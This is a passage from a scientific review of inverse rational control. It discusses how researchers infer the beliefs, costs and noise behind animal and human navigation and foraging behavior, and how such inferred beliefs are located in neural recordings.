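Alefantis and colleagues pushed drivers off course for one second, starting at an unpredictable moment, at speeds of up to 2 meters per second forward or backward and 120 degrees per second to either side. They also estimated how far drivers would have missed the target if they had ignored the pushes, by adding each push to a drive toward a similar target.

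| Average distance from the target | No push | Push | Push, if ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monkeys | 0.55 m | 0.71 m | 0.87 m |
| People | 3.13 m | 3.19 m | 4.21 m |

On a measure that accounts for the different ranges of targets, monkeys avoided 61% of the loss of accuracy that the pushes would otherwise have caused, and people avoided 89%. People tended to slow down as soon as a push began, which may have helped them tell the push from their own movement.

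The monkeys resisted backward pushes more strongly than forward ones, changing their speed by an average of 44% of the push when pushed backward and 24% when pushed forward. They may have judged the two kinds of push differently, or they may have been willing to let forward pushes carry them toward the juice. People showed no such difference.

The joystick experiment tests the internal model more directly. The researchers multiplied the monkeys' joystick gain by 1.5 or 2 for blocks of 500 trials. With the usual gain, the monkeys' slope for distance was 0.82. Doubling the gain would have raised the slope to 1.64 if they had ignored the change, but it rose only to 1.09, so they compensated for about two-thirds of the change.

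We can interpret this with the Kalman filter from the firefly model. Suppose the monkey still believes the gain is unchanged and gives the optic flow a weight *K* when it estimates its speed. If the true speed is twice what the monkey expects, the monkey estimates its speed as 1 + *K* times the expected speed, and its slope rises by a factor of 2/(1 + *K*). The observed factor of 1.33 implies a weight of 0.5. At a gain of 1.5, the same calculation gives a weight of about 0.6.

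Alternatively, the monkeys may have revised their belief about the joystick. They made most of the adjustment within the first 20 trials of a block and improved only slightly after that. Twenty trials is enough to learn a new gain, so the average slope doesn't show whether a monkey trusts its eyes or learns quickly. People had less opportunity to learn, because their gain changed at random from trial to trial. They still made about 94% of the full adjustment for distance, so they must have worked out their speed during each drive.

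Optic flow mattered most for turning. Without any optic flow, the scatter in people's stopping distances rose from 1.11 to 1.37 meters, but the scatter in their angles rose from 14 to 41 degrees. People therefore seem to have had only a vague idea of how far a given push on the joystick would turn them.

### A joystick that behaves like a car on ice

Stavropoulos and colleagues varied how quickly the joystick took effect, changing its time constant τ from trial to trial. At one extreme, the joystick's position set the volunteers' speed almost directly, while at the other it set their acceleration, so they had to brake to stop. The researchers adjusted the top speed so that a typical drive would take about the same time whatever the value of τ. The volunteers sat on a moving platform and steered by optic flow, by the platform's motion in the dark, or by both, and received no feedback.

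Compared with their own average, people traveled too far when the joystick was sluggish and not far enough when it was responsive. This error was largest in the dark, where the correlation between distance error and τ was 0.52, compared with 0.36 with optic flow alone.

The researchers explained the errors by a mistaken belief about τ. In their model, the driver combines a prior with noisy evidence about the joystick, and the estimate is

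$$\ln\hat\tau = w\ln\tau + (1-w)\,\mu, \qquad w=\frac{\lambda^2}{1+\lambda^2}$$

where μ is the center of the prior and λ is the prior's standard deviation divided by that of the evidence. The researchers replayed each person's joystick movements through a simulated joystick with the estimated τ, which gave the place where the person thought they had stopped. They then chose λ and μ to bring these believed stopping points as close as possible to where the person usually stopped for that target.

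The average λ was 1.02 with optic flow and 0.30 in the dark, which correspond to evidence weights of about 51% and 8%. In the dark, a person with a weight of 8% and a prior centered on the middle of the true range, at about 1.8 seconds, would estimate a τ of 0.6 seconds as 1.6 seconds and a τ of 3 seconds as 1.9 seconds, and so would steer as though the joystick hardly ever changed.

Several alternative models did worse. A model with a fixed τ matched the data in the dark but failed when people could see optic flow. A model that carried over the estimate from the last trial with optic flow could not fully explain the errors in the dark. A controller that ignores τ and switches from accelerating to braking at a certain distance from the goal could not fully explain them either.

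All of these comparisons assume that people try to stop at the same place whatever the joystick does, and none of the models includes a penalty for effort. Someone who dislikes braking would also travel too far on the sluggish trials, and would know it. People did brake more when the joystick was sluggish, but they may still have braked less than they thought necessary. The researchers' conclusion about beliefs is plausible, especially since the errors shrank when people could see, but they didn't test it against a dislike of braking.

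With optic flow alone, these volunteers tended to stop short, with a slope of 0.88 for distance, whereas the 2018 volunteers without feedback had overshot. A prior for slow speeds can't explain this by itself.

### Fitting inverse rational control to monkeys

Two conference abstracts report fits of inverse rational control to real subjects, and each is presented as the first application to experimental data. In the earlier one, by Chen, the fitted model captured how monkeys steered, and its parameters suggested that a monkey changes how much weight it gives its senses when the joystick behaves unexpectedly. This is one of two explanations for how the monkeys adjust to a new gain. The other is that they change their belief about the gain, and the abstract gives no numbers for comparing the two.

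The fit also suggested that the monkey values targets straight ahead more than targets off to the side. But a monkey would also seem to have this preference if it found turning tiresome or expected to miss when it had to turn. The model includes the monkey's uncertainty and the effort of its actions, so it could in principle distinguish these explanations. To tell whether it did, we would need to know how strongly the errors in the estimates were correlated.

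### Fitting inverse rational control to people with autism

In the later abstract, *Rationalizing sensorimotor deficits in autism spectrum disorder during spatial navigation* (2024), Chen, Noel and colleagues fitted the model to 14 people with autism and 25 neurotypical people. No full paper seems to have followed.

Their model has five kinds of parameter: the gain the person assumes for the joystick, the noise in its effect, the noise in the optic flow, the person's initial uncertainty, and the model's penalty for moving the joystick. Each has separate values for moving forward and turning, for ten in all. As in the simulations, the researchers looked for the combination that best matched how each person drove.

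The fitted models reproduced the behavior of both groups. On average, the people with autism took more sharply curved paths to the same targets and accelerated faster at the start. No single parameter clearly distinguished the groups, because each difference was small compared with the uncertainty of the estimates. The researchers could separate the groups better when they accounted for correlations between the errors in these estimates.

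The researchers used a linear support vector machine to find the combination of parameters that best divides the two groups. The assumed turning gain contributed most, followed by other parameters including the noise in turning and the cost of turning. They conclude that people with autism underestimate how fast they are turning and are less bothered by moving the joystick.

Using the parameters jointly does help, as it did with the rate and press cost of the foraging monkey, but choosing the combination that best separates the groups also exaggerates the separation. The abstract shows weights for eight parameters. Even if two groups of 14 and 25 people came from the same population, a standard linear discriminant fitted to eight parameters would typically place their averages about 1.1 standard deviations apart, enough to classify roughly 70% of the participants correctly in the data used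 for the fit.

The abstract gives no accuracy for participants left out of the fit, so we can't tell how much of the separation would hold in new people. It also doesn't report whether the model predicts new drives better than a simpler Bayesian model, a comparison that a reviewer of the original method had requested.

An earlier study gives little support to the conclusion about turning speed. In *Increased variability but intact integration during visual navigation in Autism Spectrum Disorder*, Noel, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2020) concluded that people with autism navigate more variably but add up their movements normally. Underestimating turning speed implies a consistent error, not just more variable behavior. The noise in turning also helped separate the groups, but Chen and colleagues don't say which group had more of it.

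### A wrong gain or a lower cost

Even if the groups differ, it isn't clear that the fits show why. Someone who underestimates their turning speed will turn too far. Someone who doesn't mind turning will also turn farther than other people, if those people stop a little early to save effort. The two reported differences would therefore change behavior in the same direction.

A simplified driver makes this exact. Suppose a target lies at an angle Θ to the side, and the driver turns through ψ degrees but believes the turn was *g*ψ. The driver wants to minimize the square of the angle they think remains plus *c* times the square of the turn. The best turn is

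$$\psi = \frac{g\,\Theta}{g^2+c}$$

Three hypothetical drivers steer to a target 30 degrees to the side. The first two have accurate beliefs, with effort costs *c* of 0.18 and 0.10. The third has the same cost as the first but assumes a joystick gain 20% below the true one. When optic flow is visible, this driver weights the flow and the joystick equally, and so believes that every turn is 10% smaller than it is.

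| | Accurate, higher cost | Accurate, lower cost | Underestimates turning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn with optic flow | 25.4° | 27.3° | 27.3° |
| Angle the driver thinks remains | 4.6° | 2.7° | 5.5° |
| Turn without optic flow | 25.4° | 27.3° | 29.3° |

The drivers in the last two columns turn equally far for every target, so ordinary stopping points can't show which of them a participant resembles, however many are recorded. The full model of Chen and colleagues also uses the path and the speed at every moment, which provide more information. But neither a curved path nor a fast start clearly favors one explanation. A driver will push the joystick harder if they think it is weak, but also if they don't mind pushing.

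The remaining rows suggest two ways to find out. Gaze should point further to the side if the driver thinks more of the turn remains, but the expected difference is under 3 degrees and would take many drives to detect. Removing the optic flow would not change how far the driver with the lower cost turns, but it would make the driver who misjudges the joystick turn even further. Alefantis and colleagues have already removed the flow for other volunteers, so doing it with these groups would be practical. However, it makes people's turns vary widely, so each person would need many trials.

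## Telling a mistaken model from a limited mind

A driver who turns too far may misjudge the joystick or may not mind turning. The driver may also know exactly how the joystick works but lose track of the turn, because their brain adds up speeds imprecisely or relies on a rule of thumb. Inverse rational control would still infer beliefs and costs in this last case, and they might fit the driver's behavior well.

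The difference matters for treatment. In *Optimal inference with suboptimal models*, Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015) discuss addiction and argue that pathological behavior can result from optimal inference based on unusual prior beliefs. Treatment would then have to change those beliefs, which would do little for someone whose problem is poor memory.

### Two reasons to discount the past

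People who predict the next item in a random sequence often rely too much on the latest items. They may believe that the odds keep changing, so that old items have gone out of date. *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction* explains the same habit by a cost that rises with the precision of a belief. The best belief under this cost is

$$\hat p(s) \propto \big[\,p(s)\,p(o \mid s)\,\big]^{1/(1+\lambda)}$$

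where *p*(*s*) is the prior, *p*(*o* | *s*) the likelihood of the new observation, and λ the price of precision. Every update weakens everything the person has learned so far, so old observations fade exponentially. They fade in nearly the same way for someone who expects change.

Suppose food is in one of two boxes and never moves. One monkey believes the food switches boxes with probability 0.125 per step. Another knows the food stays put but has a λ of 1/3, which multiplies its log-odds by 0.75 at each step. If both are 60% sure of the left box and learn nothing new, both will be about 57.5% sure one step later.

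### Predictions that differ

The rival explanations make different predictions about what should change the error.

| Source of the error | New task with the same dynamics | Informative feedback | Less time, more to remember, or higher stakes | Same evidence twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken belief | Error carries over | Error shrinks | Belief stays the same | Same answer |
| Limited resources | Error depends on how demanding the task is | Little effect | Error changes | Same answer, unless the limit adds noise |
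| Noise in inference | Error grows with the number of steps | Little effect | Error may change | Answers sometimes differ |
| Rule of thumb | Error appears where the rule fits badly | Subject may change rules | Subject may change rules | Same answer |

In the firefly task, people's overshoot shrank within 50 trials of feedback, as expected if a mistaken belief caused it. A prior for slow speeds had already explained the overshoot better than forgetful integration. In *Two time scales of adaptation in human learning rates*, people fished for crabs on six islands that called for different learning rates, and over the experiment they learned a rate for each. Evidently, beliefs about how fast the world changes can adjust to experience.

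Grujic and colleagues found that the precision of mice comparing striped patches shifted with the rewards. This suggests a limited mind, since a fixed mistake about how often each angle appears would not explain the shift. Low stakes can also make people careless. *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task* considers the possibility that its participants were "optimally lazy", departing from the best strategy in ways that hardly reduced their expected reward. Raising the reward for accuracy would test this.

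Researchers can also show people the prior distribution so that they don't have to learn it. Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert (2014) did this in *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference*, and people's responses still varied more than an ideal observer's would. The researchers traced the variability mainly to noisy estimates of the prior's parameters and to noise in the decision process. Errors that remain when people can see the prior can't come from having learned the wrong one, although people may still misread what they see.

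### When a wrong model looks like noise

Behavior that varies from trial to trial invites the conclusion that the brain is noisy. Beck, Ma and colleagues (2012), in *Not Noisy, Just Wrong*, argue that much of the variability in complex tasks comes instead from deterministic but suboptimal inference. (Pitkow is one of the coauthors.)

They give the example of a politician who receives two polls every week, one of 900 people and one of 100. The best estimate gives the larger poll 90% of the weight. A politician who wrongly assumes that the polls are the same size will average them. If true approval stays at 60%, the best estimate has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the simple average. The politician makes no arithmetic errors, but the mistaken assumption accounts for nearly two-thirds of the variance in the estimate.

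Wrong assumptions can also amplify existing noise. Beck and colleagues simulated two detectors that judged whether a striped patch tilted left or right in a slightly noisy image. One detector suited the patch, while the other suited stripes half as wide. When they scaled both to give the same average response, the second detector's responses had a standard deviation 54 times as large. Adding more neurons averages out noise that is independent from neuron to neuron, but it doesn't remove the effect of weighting the evidence wrongly.

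Repeating exactly the same evidence can help separate a wrong computation from a noisy one, because a wrong computation without noise gives the same answer each time. For example, a politician with a mistaken model of polls would give the same estimate after seeing identical polls twice. The separation is imperfect because the noise in a subject's senses differs between repetitions, and a wrong model can amplify it.

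### Showing people the same cards twice

*Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality* (Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues, 2016) used repetition to divide up people's errors. Participants saw 2 to 16 tilted patterns, or "cards", at about three per second, and said which of two or three decks they came from. With two decks, one favored a tilt of 45 degrees and the other −45 degrees, but the cards varied widely around those angles. A card at 45 degrees multiplied the odds of the first deck by 2.7, and one at 15 degrees by 1.65. A colored ring showed throughout which tilts went with which deck, and participants learned the right answer after each choice.

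Errors could enter when people saw the tilt, when they turned the tilts into evidence and added it up (inference), or when they chose. Noise in the final choice should not depend on the number of cards, but the variability in people's choices rose almost in proportion to it. If vision were the source, people would need to have trouble distinguishing tilts 19 degrees apart with two decks and 23 degrees apart with three, even though the cards looked the same. In a second experiment, the measured threshold was 2.4 degrees. In a fit that included all three sources, inference accounted for 89% of the excess variability in the first experiment and 96% in the second.

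In a third experiment, every sequence of cards appeared again later without the participants' knowledge. Suppose two people each choose the wrong deck on 20% of trials. One follows a wrong rule exactly, so they always give the same answer to the same cards. The other has the right rule but adds up the evidence so noisily that each sequence has a 20% chance of a wrong answer. This second person gives the same answer both times a sequence appears only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

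Participants fell between these extremes. Drugowitsch and colleagues attributed 33% of the excess variability to consistent biases with two decks and 37% with three. Most of the rest was noise in inference, and with two decks this noise destroyed about 29% of the information in each card.

The biases included giving too much weight to the latest cards and to tilts near vertical or horizontal. Someone who believed that the deck might change partway through a sequence would be expected to give the latest cards more weight. Even so, a stable false belief could explain at most about a third of the errors. A belief that changed between the two showings would count as noise, but the researchers looked for slow drifts in people's biases and found no sign that these had distorted the results.

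Accuracy also didn't improve over the experiment, despite the feedback. This is only weak evidence against a correctable mistake, because being told the right deck after 16 cards gives little information about how much weight each card should have had.

The noise could have more than one cause. If memory gradually becomes corrupted, showing the cards faster should make choices less variable, but if the brain can't process cards properly in quick succession, it should make choices more variable. Drugowitsch and colleagues suggested both possibilities but did not test them.

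These results suggest that inverse rational control can attribute noise to the wrong source. The belief update of Kwon and colleagues has no randomness, so if a person adds up speeds noisily, that noise will show up in the estimates of something else. In the card task, attributing noise to vision made people's eyesight look almost nine times worse than it was. Chen, Noel and colleagues' estimates of optic-flow noise in people with and without autism could contain a similar error. The foraging model of Wu and colleagues is less prone to it because it lets beliefs drift at random into neighboring bins.

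### Steady but wrong, or flexible but erratic

Even without noise, a subject may have to choose between different errors. Filipowicz, Glaze and colleagues (2020), in *Pupil diameter encodes the idiosyncratic, cognitive complexity of belief updating*, asked 78 people to predict whether the next tone would come from a source on the left or the right. A fifth of the tones came from the wrong side. The source switched sides with probability 0.01, 0.30 or 0.99 per trial, and this rate changed without warning. Median accuracy at these rates was 82%, 59% and 63%.

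The researchers fitted a Bayesian learner that infers both the source and the switching rate. Its key parameter is the range of switching rates that the person considers plausible. A person with a wide range adapts well when the rate changes but also reacts to chance runs of tones. A person with a narrow range makes steadier choices but adapts poorly. Statisticians call this a trade-off between bias and variance. Filipowicz and colleagues found it in their participants. They report that in an earlier experiment they had also traced much of the difference between people to the complexity of their strategies.

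A narrow range of candidate rates may mean that a person believes the world changes at a familiar rate, or that they can keep only a few rates in mind. Either would make them adapt poorly. The fitted parameter therefore measures how flexibly a person learns, and a test with a heavier memory load would help distinguish the two explanations.

The trade-off can make a bias useful. Foraging monkeys often divide their choices more evenly between two options than the rewards would suggest, which researchers call undermatching. *Deviation from the matching law reflects an optimal strategy* reports that in sessions with more undermatching, the monkeys' choices varied less and they harvested rewards more efficiently. An analyst who explained the undermatching as a mistaken belief would have described a beneficial strategy as an error. However, *Suboptimal human inference can invert the bias-variance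 trade-off* reports that the trade-off can reverse when people solve a problem with a suboptimal strategy.

### Mistaken beliefs about one's own limits

A subject can have a limit and also be mistaken about it. In six experiments, Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues (2019, *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference*) asked people to judge the average tilt of several striped patches. They conclude that people allow for noise in what they see but overlook the noise that arises when they combine the patches.

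Suppose a quantity has a prior variance of 1, and that seeing it and then thinking about it each add noise with variance 1. A person who knows about both kinds of noise should give the result a weight of 1/3 and the prior a weight of 2/3. A person who overlooks the noise from thinking gives each a weight of 1/2. An experimenter who assumes that this person knows the total noise will infer a prior variance of 2, twice the real one, even though the person's prior was correct and their only mistake was to overlook the noise in their own thinking.

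Remington, Parks and Jazayeri (2018), in *Late Bayesian inference in mental transformations*, found that people's answers became more biased when a task required more complex mental steps. People who do allow for noise in their own thinking should show this pattern, because they would lean more on their prior expectations as the noise grew. The two studies used different tasks, and it isn't clear when people notice this kind of noise.

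### What a fair comparison needs

When researchers compare models of these explanations, they can only find the best of the models they tried. *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making* (Rahnev and Denison, 2018) reviews eight classes of suboptimal perceptual decisions. The proposed causes include every part of a Bayesian model: the likelihood, the prior, the cost function and the decision rule. For example, people asked whether they saw a faint signal may say "no" too often because a false "yes" feels like lying.

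Averages can hide these errors. Rahnev and Denison reanalyzed data from 17 people who each completed four sessions of 480 trials, judging which way a pattern was tilted. In 57 of the 68 sessions, the person favored one answer by more than chance would explain, and these biases were fairly stable from session to session. Rahnev and Denison want researchers to stop asking whether behavior is optimal and to test detailed models instead. Summerfield and Li (2018) reply that it still matters why people make suboptimal decisions, and suggest that perceptual distortions make the brain's coding and computation more efficient.

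A comparison between models is unfair if only one of them can account for random errors. A model with mistaken beliefs and exact arithmetic may fit worse than a rule of thumb with noisy arithmetic merely because the subject's arithmetic is noisy. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* recommends testing Bayesian strategies and rules of thumb both with and without computational imprecision. Every model should also allow for lapses of attention and a bias toward one response in the same way, as the models of Drugowitsch and colleagues do.

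Testing predictions in new conditions also helps here. The sensory explanation of the card task failed such a test, because the threshold that fitted two decks did not fit three. New conditions would also help separate the two kinds of mental cost that *Biases and Variability from Costly Bayesian Inference* compares. A cost on precision makes inferred probabilities less extreme than the true ones, while a cost on unpredictability makes people underestimate rare events. Most experiments have used events with a probability of one half, where neither bias can appear.

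Before collecting data, researchers can simulate subjects of each type, fit every model to each simulated subject, and tabulate how often they select the right model in a confusion matrix. For the two monkeys that discount the past, suppose each has 400 chances to press the left box, where a press has a reward of −0.8, food has a reward of 1, and the temperature is 0.2.

| Confidence before the step | One step later, expects switches | One step later, pays for precision | Right model wins |
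|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 50% |
| 75% | 69% | 70% | 57% |
| 95% | 84% | 90% | 94% |
| 99% | 87% | 97% | 99% |

An experimenter who never lets the monkeys become more than 75% sure can do little better than chance. These figures also assume that the experimenter knows the expected switching rate and λ. If both are unknown, testing only at 95% confidence doesn't help either, because a λ of 0.8 would also lower it to 84%. The experimenter would need choices at several levels of confidence. Drugowitsch and colleagues ran this kind of check by simulating sensory, inference and selection noise and testing whether their comparison identified each one.

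### Inferring beliefs without assuming rationality

An experimenter can avoid some of these disputes by estimating how a subject updates beliefs and acts on them, without assuming that either is the best response to anything. Suppose someone follows a moving target with a cursor. If *m* is the distance they believe separates the two, *m̂* the distance they predicted, and *o* what they see, a simple linear model is

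$$m_t = \hat m_t + K\,(o_t - \hat m_t) + \text{internal noise}, \qquad a_t = L\,m_t + \text{motor noise}$$

The estimator gain *K* is the weight the person gives to new evidence, and the control gain *L* is the share of the believed distance they correct at each step. Inverse rational control would calculate both from the person's assumed noise levels and costs. Without assuming rationality, the experimenter estimates them directly.

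A 2026 conference abstract, *Inferring Beliefs and Control Parameters from Continuous Behavior*, describes a method of this kind that needs no cost function. Its model is linear with Gaussian noise, so the likelihood has an exact formula and expectation-maximization works without sampling what the person might have seen. With simulated subjects, parameter errors were below 5%. Fitting several people's tracking data took under five minutes on a laptop.

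People's control gains fell as the target became harder to see. In the standard theory of optimal control for linear systems with Gaussian noise, the best control gain *L* does not depend on how noisy the observations are. An analyst who assumed that theory would have to explain the weaker corrections some other way, such as by a greater dislike of moving when the target is blurred. The researchers' best explanation is that sensory and internal noise both rise with difficulty. Internal noise breaks this independence, so the weaker corrections might even be a rational response to it.

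Without assuming that people act rationally, it is harder to infer their beliefs from their movements. Suppose one person judges distances correctly and corrects 40% of the remaining distance at each step. Another thinks that every distance, including those the cursor covers, is half its true size, and corrects 80%. A third thinks that distances are a quarter of their true size and corrects 160%. All three move identically. A rational person who wants to reach the target and dislikes effort would never aim past it, so assuming rationality rules out the third person but not the second. Without that assumption, the experimenter has to exclude both by assuming that people know how their observations relate to the real distance.

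The gains also don't explain why the person moves as they do, so they are a poor guide to how the person will move when the payoffs change. If the second person minimizes the squared distance they think will remain plus *c* times the square of the movement, then *L* = 1/(1 + *c*), and a gain of 0.8 implies a *c* of 0.25. Doubling the penalty for movement should lower the gain to 0.67. An experimenter who has estimated only the gain would have to run the new experiment to find the new value.

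## Finding inferred beliefs in neural activity

Behavior alone often leaves several pairs of beliefs and rewards equally plausible, and brain recordings might provide evidence for choosing between them. If a monkey's brain keeps a running estimate of whether the box holds food, an experimenter could try to read that estimate and compare it with the one inferred from the monkey's presses.

### Encoding, recoding and decoding

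Pitkow and Angelaki (2017), in *How the Brain Might Work*, divide the brain's work into three overlapping processes. Encoding relates what an animal senses to its patterns of neural activity, recoding transforms those patterns into others, and decoding uses neural activity to produce actions. Pitkow and Angelaki advise researchers to follow quantities that matter for the task, such as an estimate and its uncertainty, because a brain could carry out the same computation in many equivalent ways.

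In *Rational thoughts in neural codes*, Wu and colleagues use this division to interpret neural data in the light of a rational model fitted to behavior. With the fitted parameters θ, the inferred belief *b* and a list *r* of firing rates, the simplest version of the scheme is

$$\hat b_t = w \cdot r_t, \qquad \hat b_{t+1} \approx f_\theta(\hat b_t, a_t, o_{t+1}), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a \mid \hat b_t)$$

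The first expression is the encoding step. The experimenter chooses weights *w* that make the readout match the inferred belief on part of the recording, then checks the match on the rest. The second is the recoding step, which tests whether the readout changes from moment to moment as the fitted model predicts a belief should. The third tests whether the readout predicts what the animal does.

Encoding is the easiest step to pass, since almost any activity that rises after a meal will correlate with a belief that does too. Recoding is harder because it concerns moments when the readout differs from the fitted belief. Suppose the light is off, and in the fitted model the monkey assumes food appears with probability 0.20 and vanishes with probability 0.10. One step after a meal, its belief should be 0.20, but the readout is 0.30. If the extra 0.10 is noise in the recording, the next readout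 should average 0.34, as the fitted model predicts. If the monkey's belief really is 0.30, the next readout should average 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.41.

The decoding step also depends on such disagreements between the fitted belief and the neural readout. Suppose a monkey has one last chance to press, with the usual press cost of 0.3 and temperature of 0.2. If the fitted belief is 0.28 and the readout is 0.45, the predicted chance of a press is 48% from the fit and 68% from the readout. If neural activity predicts presses no better than the fitted belief does, the experimenter learns nothing new from it about why the monkey presses.

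In the foraging model, the experimenter infers the belief partly from the action that follows it, so a neuron that only prepares the arm to press would correlate with the inferred belief. In the earlier example of a monkey whose belief was equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.4, the inferred belief averages 0.32 if the monkey then presses and 0.28 if it waits. The experimenter can avoid this circularity by fitting θ to one set of sessions and calculating the beliefs in another from the colors and past presses alone.

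### A test on an artificial network

Wu and colleagues tried the scheme on simulated agents that foraged suboptimally, and recovered the rules for how the beliefs in the agents' neural activity changed. This activity came from an artificial network, not an animal. Pitkow says in a seminar abstract that the researchers had trained the network on a version of the foraging task. They first analyzed the network's behavior to find its "rational thoughts", then looked for those thoughts in its activity.

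The test shows that the three steps can work when a network's activity encodes a belief. The conditions were favorable, because an experimenter can record every unit of an artificial network, and the network has no body whose posture, eye movements or thirst would affect its activity.

Finding a belief in neural activity is weak evidence that the animal computes beliefs by Bayes' rule, since learning to predict reward can produce much the same activity. *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* trained recurrent networks only to estimate value, meaning future reward, in tasks with hidden states. It then fitted a linear readout to predict the true hidden state from the networks' activity. On held-out sessions, the readout predicted the state almost as well as exact Bayesian beliefs did, and much better than a readout from the same networks before training.

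### A hidden goal in parietal cortex

In the firefly task, the hidden quantity to look for in neural activity is the monkey's displacement from the vanished target. In *Dynamical latent state computation in the male macaque posterior parietal cortex* (2023), Lakshminarasimhan, Avila and colleagues recorded from area 7a while monkeys did this task. They chose this area because it is at the top of the brain's motion-processing pathway, it projects directly to the hippocampal formation, and damage to it affects navigation.

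Single neurons in area 7a encoded the monkey's displacement from the goal, and the researchers could decode this displacement over time from the population's activity. The displacement was defined by the task, not inferred by fitting a model of the monkey's beliefs. However, the decoded estimates predicted how well the monkey navigated on individual trials, as they should if the activity reflects the monkey's own estimate. Alertness might also improve steering and make the activity less noisy, so this link alone doesn't show that the activity reflects the monkey's estimate.

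Displacement from the goal is also related to many other things. It shrinks as the drive goes on, it depends on how the monkey has moved the joystick, and the monkey's eyes tend to follow the invisible target. An experimenter could therefore decode the displacement to some extent from neurons that respond to elapsed time, joystick movement or eye position.

The most useful evidence against such explanations comes from changes to the task that disturbed the monkeys' model of the world. These changes altered how neurons interacted and how they represented the hidden displacement, but not how they represented sensory and motor variables. A signal that merely reflected movement or optic flow should not have changed either. An artificial network trained on the task behaved similarly, which led Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues to suggest that the interactions between parietal neurons come to embody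 a model of the world.

*Coding of latent variables in sensory, parietal, and frontal cortices* compares area 7a with a motion-sensitive area and the prefrontal cortex in the same task. Prefrontal neurons were the most likely to reflect hidden quantities such as the distance to the target, but neurons in the motion-sensitive area did too. The hidden quantities were again calculated from the monkey's actual position. Comparing the activity with a fitted belief would better test whether the neurons reflect what the monkey believes, especially on drives where it stops in the wrong place.

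### Monkeys that forage without restraint

In *Population coding of strategic variables during foraging in freely moving macaques*, two monkeys walked between two boxes 120 cm apart. After each reward, the next one became available after a random delay averaging 10 to 30 seconds and stayed available until the monkey pressed the button. A grid of electrodes implanted in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex sent signals wirelessly. The researchers recorded 1,323 units, each a single neuron or a small cluster, over 30 sessions.

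Two quantities that a monkey could use to predict reward are the waiting time since the last press and the reward ratio, which is the share of recent rewards that came from the current box. Before a press, the activity of about 35% of the units was correlated with the waiting time, and the activity of 23% with the reward ratio.

Movement could produce such correlations, so the researchers removed the part of the activity related to walking. In a control experiment with one monkey, no more than 9% of neurons were then correlated with arm movement, 7% with pupil size and 4% with eye speed. The monkeys' head, arm and eye movements before a press also didn't differ reliably depending on whether they then stayed or switched boxes.

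Both quantities came from the experimenters' records of presses and deliveries. The researchers chose how much past time to include in the reward ratio by matching it to the boxes' scheduled rates rather than by fitting it to the monkeys' choices. They then found a small set of activity patterns that varied with these quantities and compared how well the patterns and the quantities predicted what happened next.

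| What the researchers predicted | Better predictor |
|---|---|
| Whether the press would earn a reward | The recorded quantities |
| Whether the monkey would stay or switch boxes | The matching neural patterns |
| How long the monkey would wait before its next press | The matching neural patterns |

We would expect this if the patterns reflect the monkey's imperfect estimates, because the box responds to the actual waiting time but the monkey acts on the time it perceives. Ten neural patterns also predicted the monkey's choices as accurately as the activity of all the recorded neurons did, so they contained most of the choice-related information in the recording.

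The researchers interpret the patterns as the monkeys' subjective beliefs, but other mental states could partly explain why the patterns predict a switch better than the clock does. A monkey that has waited a long time may also be restless or already planning to leave. If the same neurons reflect those states, the patterns will be better predictors even if the monkey's sense of time is perfect.

The recordings are evidence against the monkeys simply switching boxes after a certain number of unrewarded presses. That rule divides choices between the boxes much as an agent that knows the probability of reward would, but it doesn't take time into account, so it gives no reason to expect activity related to waiting time to predict choices. The monkeys' behavior is also evidence against the rule, since an unrewarded press raised the chance of switching by 9.5 percentage points after a short wait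 and 16.5 after a long one. The recordings don't show which reward rates the monkeys assumed or how much they disliked walking.

### What mice expect, across the whole brain

In the largest of these studies, *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* (2025), Findling, Hubert and colleagues did compare a belief calculated from the task with one fitted to behavior. They analyzed recordings from 242 brain regions. The mice turned a wheel to center a striped patch that appeared on the left or right of a screen. The patch appeared on the right with probability 0.2 or 0.8, and this probability switched without warning after 20 to 100 trials. On some trials the patch was invisible, so the mouse could rely only on its expectations. The 139 mice chose correctly on 58.7% of these trials.

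The researchers calculated the Bayes-optimal prior, which is the probability that a mouse with full knowledge of the task, after seeing the same patches, would assign to the next patch appearing on the right. They then tried to decode this prior from neural activity between trials, when the wheel was nearly still. In one recording of 160 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, the decoded prior accounted for 35% of the variation in the Bayes-optimal prior.

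Such figures are misleading because the electrodes drift and the prior changes gradually, and two slow signals can match by chance. To estimate this effect, Findling and colleagues generated fake sequences of patches by the same random process, calculated the prior for each one, and decoded it from the same real activity. For the orbitofrontal recording, the typical fake sequence gave 7%, which leaves a corrected figure of 28%.

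By this test, 73 of the 242 regions encoded the prior, when about 12 would pass by chance. They included early visual areas as well as motor areas. After the researchers added images of activity across the surface of the cortex and corrected for the number of tests, 58 regions remained. When they decoded the true probability of the current block, which the mice could not know, only 47 regions passed the original test.

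A mouse that expects the patch on the right might lean or look that way, so activity that seems to encode the prior could instead reflect its posture or gaze. The researchers could decode the prior from video of the mice's bodies in 65 of 171 sessions. They then subtracted the part of the prior that the video predicted and decoded the remainder from the brain. Regions that encoded the full prior well also encoded the remainder well, with a correlation of 0.89. The same check with eye position gave a correlation of 0.80 in the two early visual areas. Movements that the cameras missed could still contribute.

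The mice's choices suggested that their expectations were not Bayes-optimal. In the best model of their behavior, a mouse's expectation is an average of its own recent choices, with each new choice getting roughly a sixth of the weight. Findling and colleagues call this the action kernel prior. With the best possible weighting, a mouse using it would perform only 1.9% worse than with the Bayes-optimal prior.

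Neural activity also supported this model, since the action kernel prior was easier to decode than the Bayes-optimal one. The researchers could not test this region by region, because a fair test would need fake sequences of choices, and generating them would require an exact model of how the mouse chooses. Beliefs inferred by inverse rational control would present the same problem whenever they depend on the animal's past actions.

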